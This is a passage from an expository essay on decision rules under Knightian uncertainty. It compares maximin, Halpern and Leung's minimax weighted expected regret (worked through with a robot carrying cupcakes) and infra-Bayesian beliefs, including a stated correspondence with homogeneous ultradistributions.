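With a single reward, this conflict disappears. If an agent does as well as possible both when nature always produces A and when it always produces B, then in each case it earns at least as much as any agent could guarantee without knowing which case it was in.

Kosoy asks whether any rules are learnable besides the Hurwicz rule, which includes maximin as a special case, and the rules that never penalise nature for having more options. The question still appears to be open. Another learnable rule would suggest a useful generalisation of infra-Bayesianism, while a proof that none exists would give maximin a new kind of justification, since the classic axioms for decision rules don't involve learning.

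Even this proof would allow the Hurwicz rule at every value of t, so Kosoy would still need the reduction to reach maximin. Minimax regret isn't a candidate in its usual form, because it scores each policy against others, not only by its own results. Still, this proof is the most promising answer to Shah's request for an account of which rules work, because it can exclude rules without appealing to anyone's taste for caution.

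### Weighted regret

A rule outside Kosoy's test deals with one of maximin's main faults, that a far-fetched distribution counts as much as a likely one. Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give every distribution P a weight α_P between 0 and 1, with at least one distribution at 1. The agent then follows the rule:

choose π to minimise the maximum of α_P · (expected regret of π under P) over all P.

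If all the weights are 1, the rule is ordinary minimax regret. If there is only one distribution, it is expected-utility maximisation. The agent takes the largest of the weighted regrets instead of adding them up, so the weights aren't a prior. They needn't sum to 1, so infinitely many hypotheses can all have full weight.

In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs. The fall breaks either one cupcake or ten, depending on the height of the stairs. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or pay to open the box and count.

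| Action | Utility if 1 is broken | Utility if 10 are broken | Largest regret | Largest weighted regret after good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | about 3,850 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

An expected-utility maximiser's choice depends on very small differences in its prior. If one broken cupcake and ten broken cupcakes are equally likely, it checks. It continues if one broken cupcake has a probability of 51%, and goes back if ten have a probability of 51%. Maximin goes back, and minimax regret checks.

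Now a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Halpern and Leung multiply each distribution's weight by the probability of this news under that distribution, then rescale so that the largest weight is 1. The case with ten broken cupcakes now has a weight of about 0.385, so the robot continues. Hearing that about the first 74 were intact would have been enough to change its choice.

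A maximin agent that treats the two cases as a single credal set would still go back, even after hearing that 990 cupcakes were intact, because the other ten might all be broken. The infra-Bayesian update doesn't change this. Any plan that includes continuing while ten broken cupcakes are still possible has negative expected utility if those ten are broken, whereas always going back guarantees 0. An infra-Bayesian agent could learn from the news if it treated the two cases as separate hypotheses with prior weights, but it would need the prior that Halpern and Leung want to avoid.

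Weighted regret also approaches expected utility as evidence accumulates, since the weights of distributions that predict badly fall towards 0. This requires a stable source of evidence. If someone tosses a different coin every time, past tosses don't show which distribution governs the next one, and Halpern and Leung advise against updating the weights this way.

Their update keeps the agent consistent in a limited sense. Suppose all the plans on the agent's menu do the same thing outside an event D. After learning that D has happened, the agent prefers one action to another exactly when it would have preferred the matching plan beforehand. These plans cause no regret outside D, so the agent doesn't have to remember what it would have earned there. But an agent that starts with a larger menu, whose plans also differ outside D, may have unavoidable regret there, and can then pick a plan that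 it no longer wants to follow once D happens.

Halpern and Leung also compare the axioms behind the rules, which clarifies the choice between maximin and regret. Expected utility satisfies the standard independence axiom and ranks two options the same way whatever else is on the menu. Given a few basic axioms, it is the only kind of rule that does both. Maximin also ranks two options the same way on every menu, but it satisfies only a weaker form of independence. Weighted regret satisfies a form of independence in which the agent mixes every option on the menu with the same third act, but adding an option can change how it ranks two others. An agent that departs from expected utility to allow for Knightian uncertainty therefore has to give up one of these properties, and neither is obviously less important.

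### The same beliefs under two rules

The full version of *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives the rule in a form that looks very close to infra-Bayesianism. If we treat regret as negative utility, the value of a policy is the minimum of α_P · E_P[−regret] over all P. This is a lower expectation over affine measures with scale factors α_P and no offsets.

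In July 2026, Dalrymple stated a theorem that makes the match exact, as part of his proposal to represent beliefs by scores of inconsistency. The belief states of weighted regret correspond one to one with a class of infra-Bayesian beliefs called homogeneous ultradistributions. These are closed, convex sets of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. A distribution with weight 0.385, for example, becomes one whose probabilities add up to 0.385. Each set contains at least one full distribution and every scaled-down copy of its members. Agents use these sets with losses, so missing probability counts as no loss.

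Dalrymple also proves that Halpern and Leung's weight update matches adding scores in his framework. If a weight of α corresponds to a score of ln(1/α), multiplying weights is the same as adding scores. In infra-Bayesian terms, this weight update is the one for an agent that assigns no loss to the histories an observation rules out.

Two robots with the same beliefs can therefore choose different actions if they use different decision rules. After the good news, the robot's weights are 1 for one broken cupcake and 0.385 for ten. Suppose an infra-Bayesian robot with these weights defines its loss as 10,000 minus its utility. Its largest weighted loss is about 7,700 if it continues, 10,000 if it goes back and about 5,800 if it checks, so it checks, while a robot that uses weighted regret continues.

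Halpern and Leung note that the economists Chateauneuf and Faro also developed a version of maximin for similar weighted sets, but didn't say how the weights should change with new information. Like affine measures, weights therefore don't favour either maximin or regret.

With weighted losses, the decision can also depend on the choice of zero point, a problem plain maximin doesn't have. If the infra-Bayesian robot measures its loss from a utility of 20,000 instead of 10,000, its largest weighted loss is about 11,600 for continuing and 14,999 for checking, so it continues. With an ordinary credal set, moving the zero point would add the same amount to every policy's loss, so the decision would stay the same. Weighted regret measures loss from the best option available in each case, so the designer doesn't have to pick an arbitrary zero point, but the robot's decision then depends on which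 options are available.
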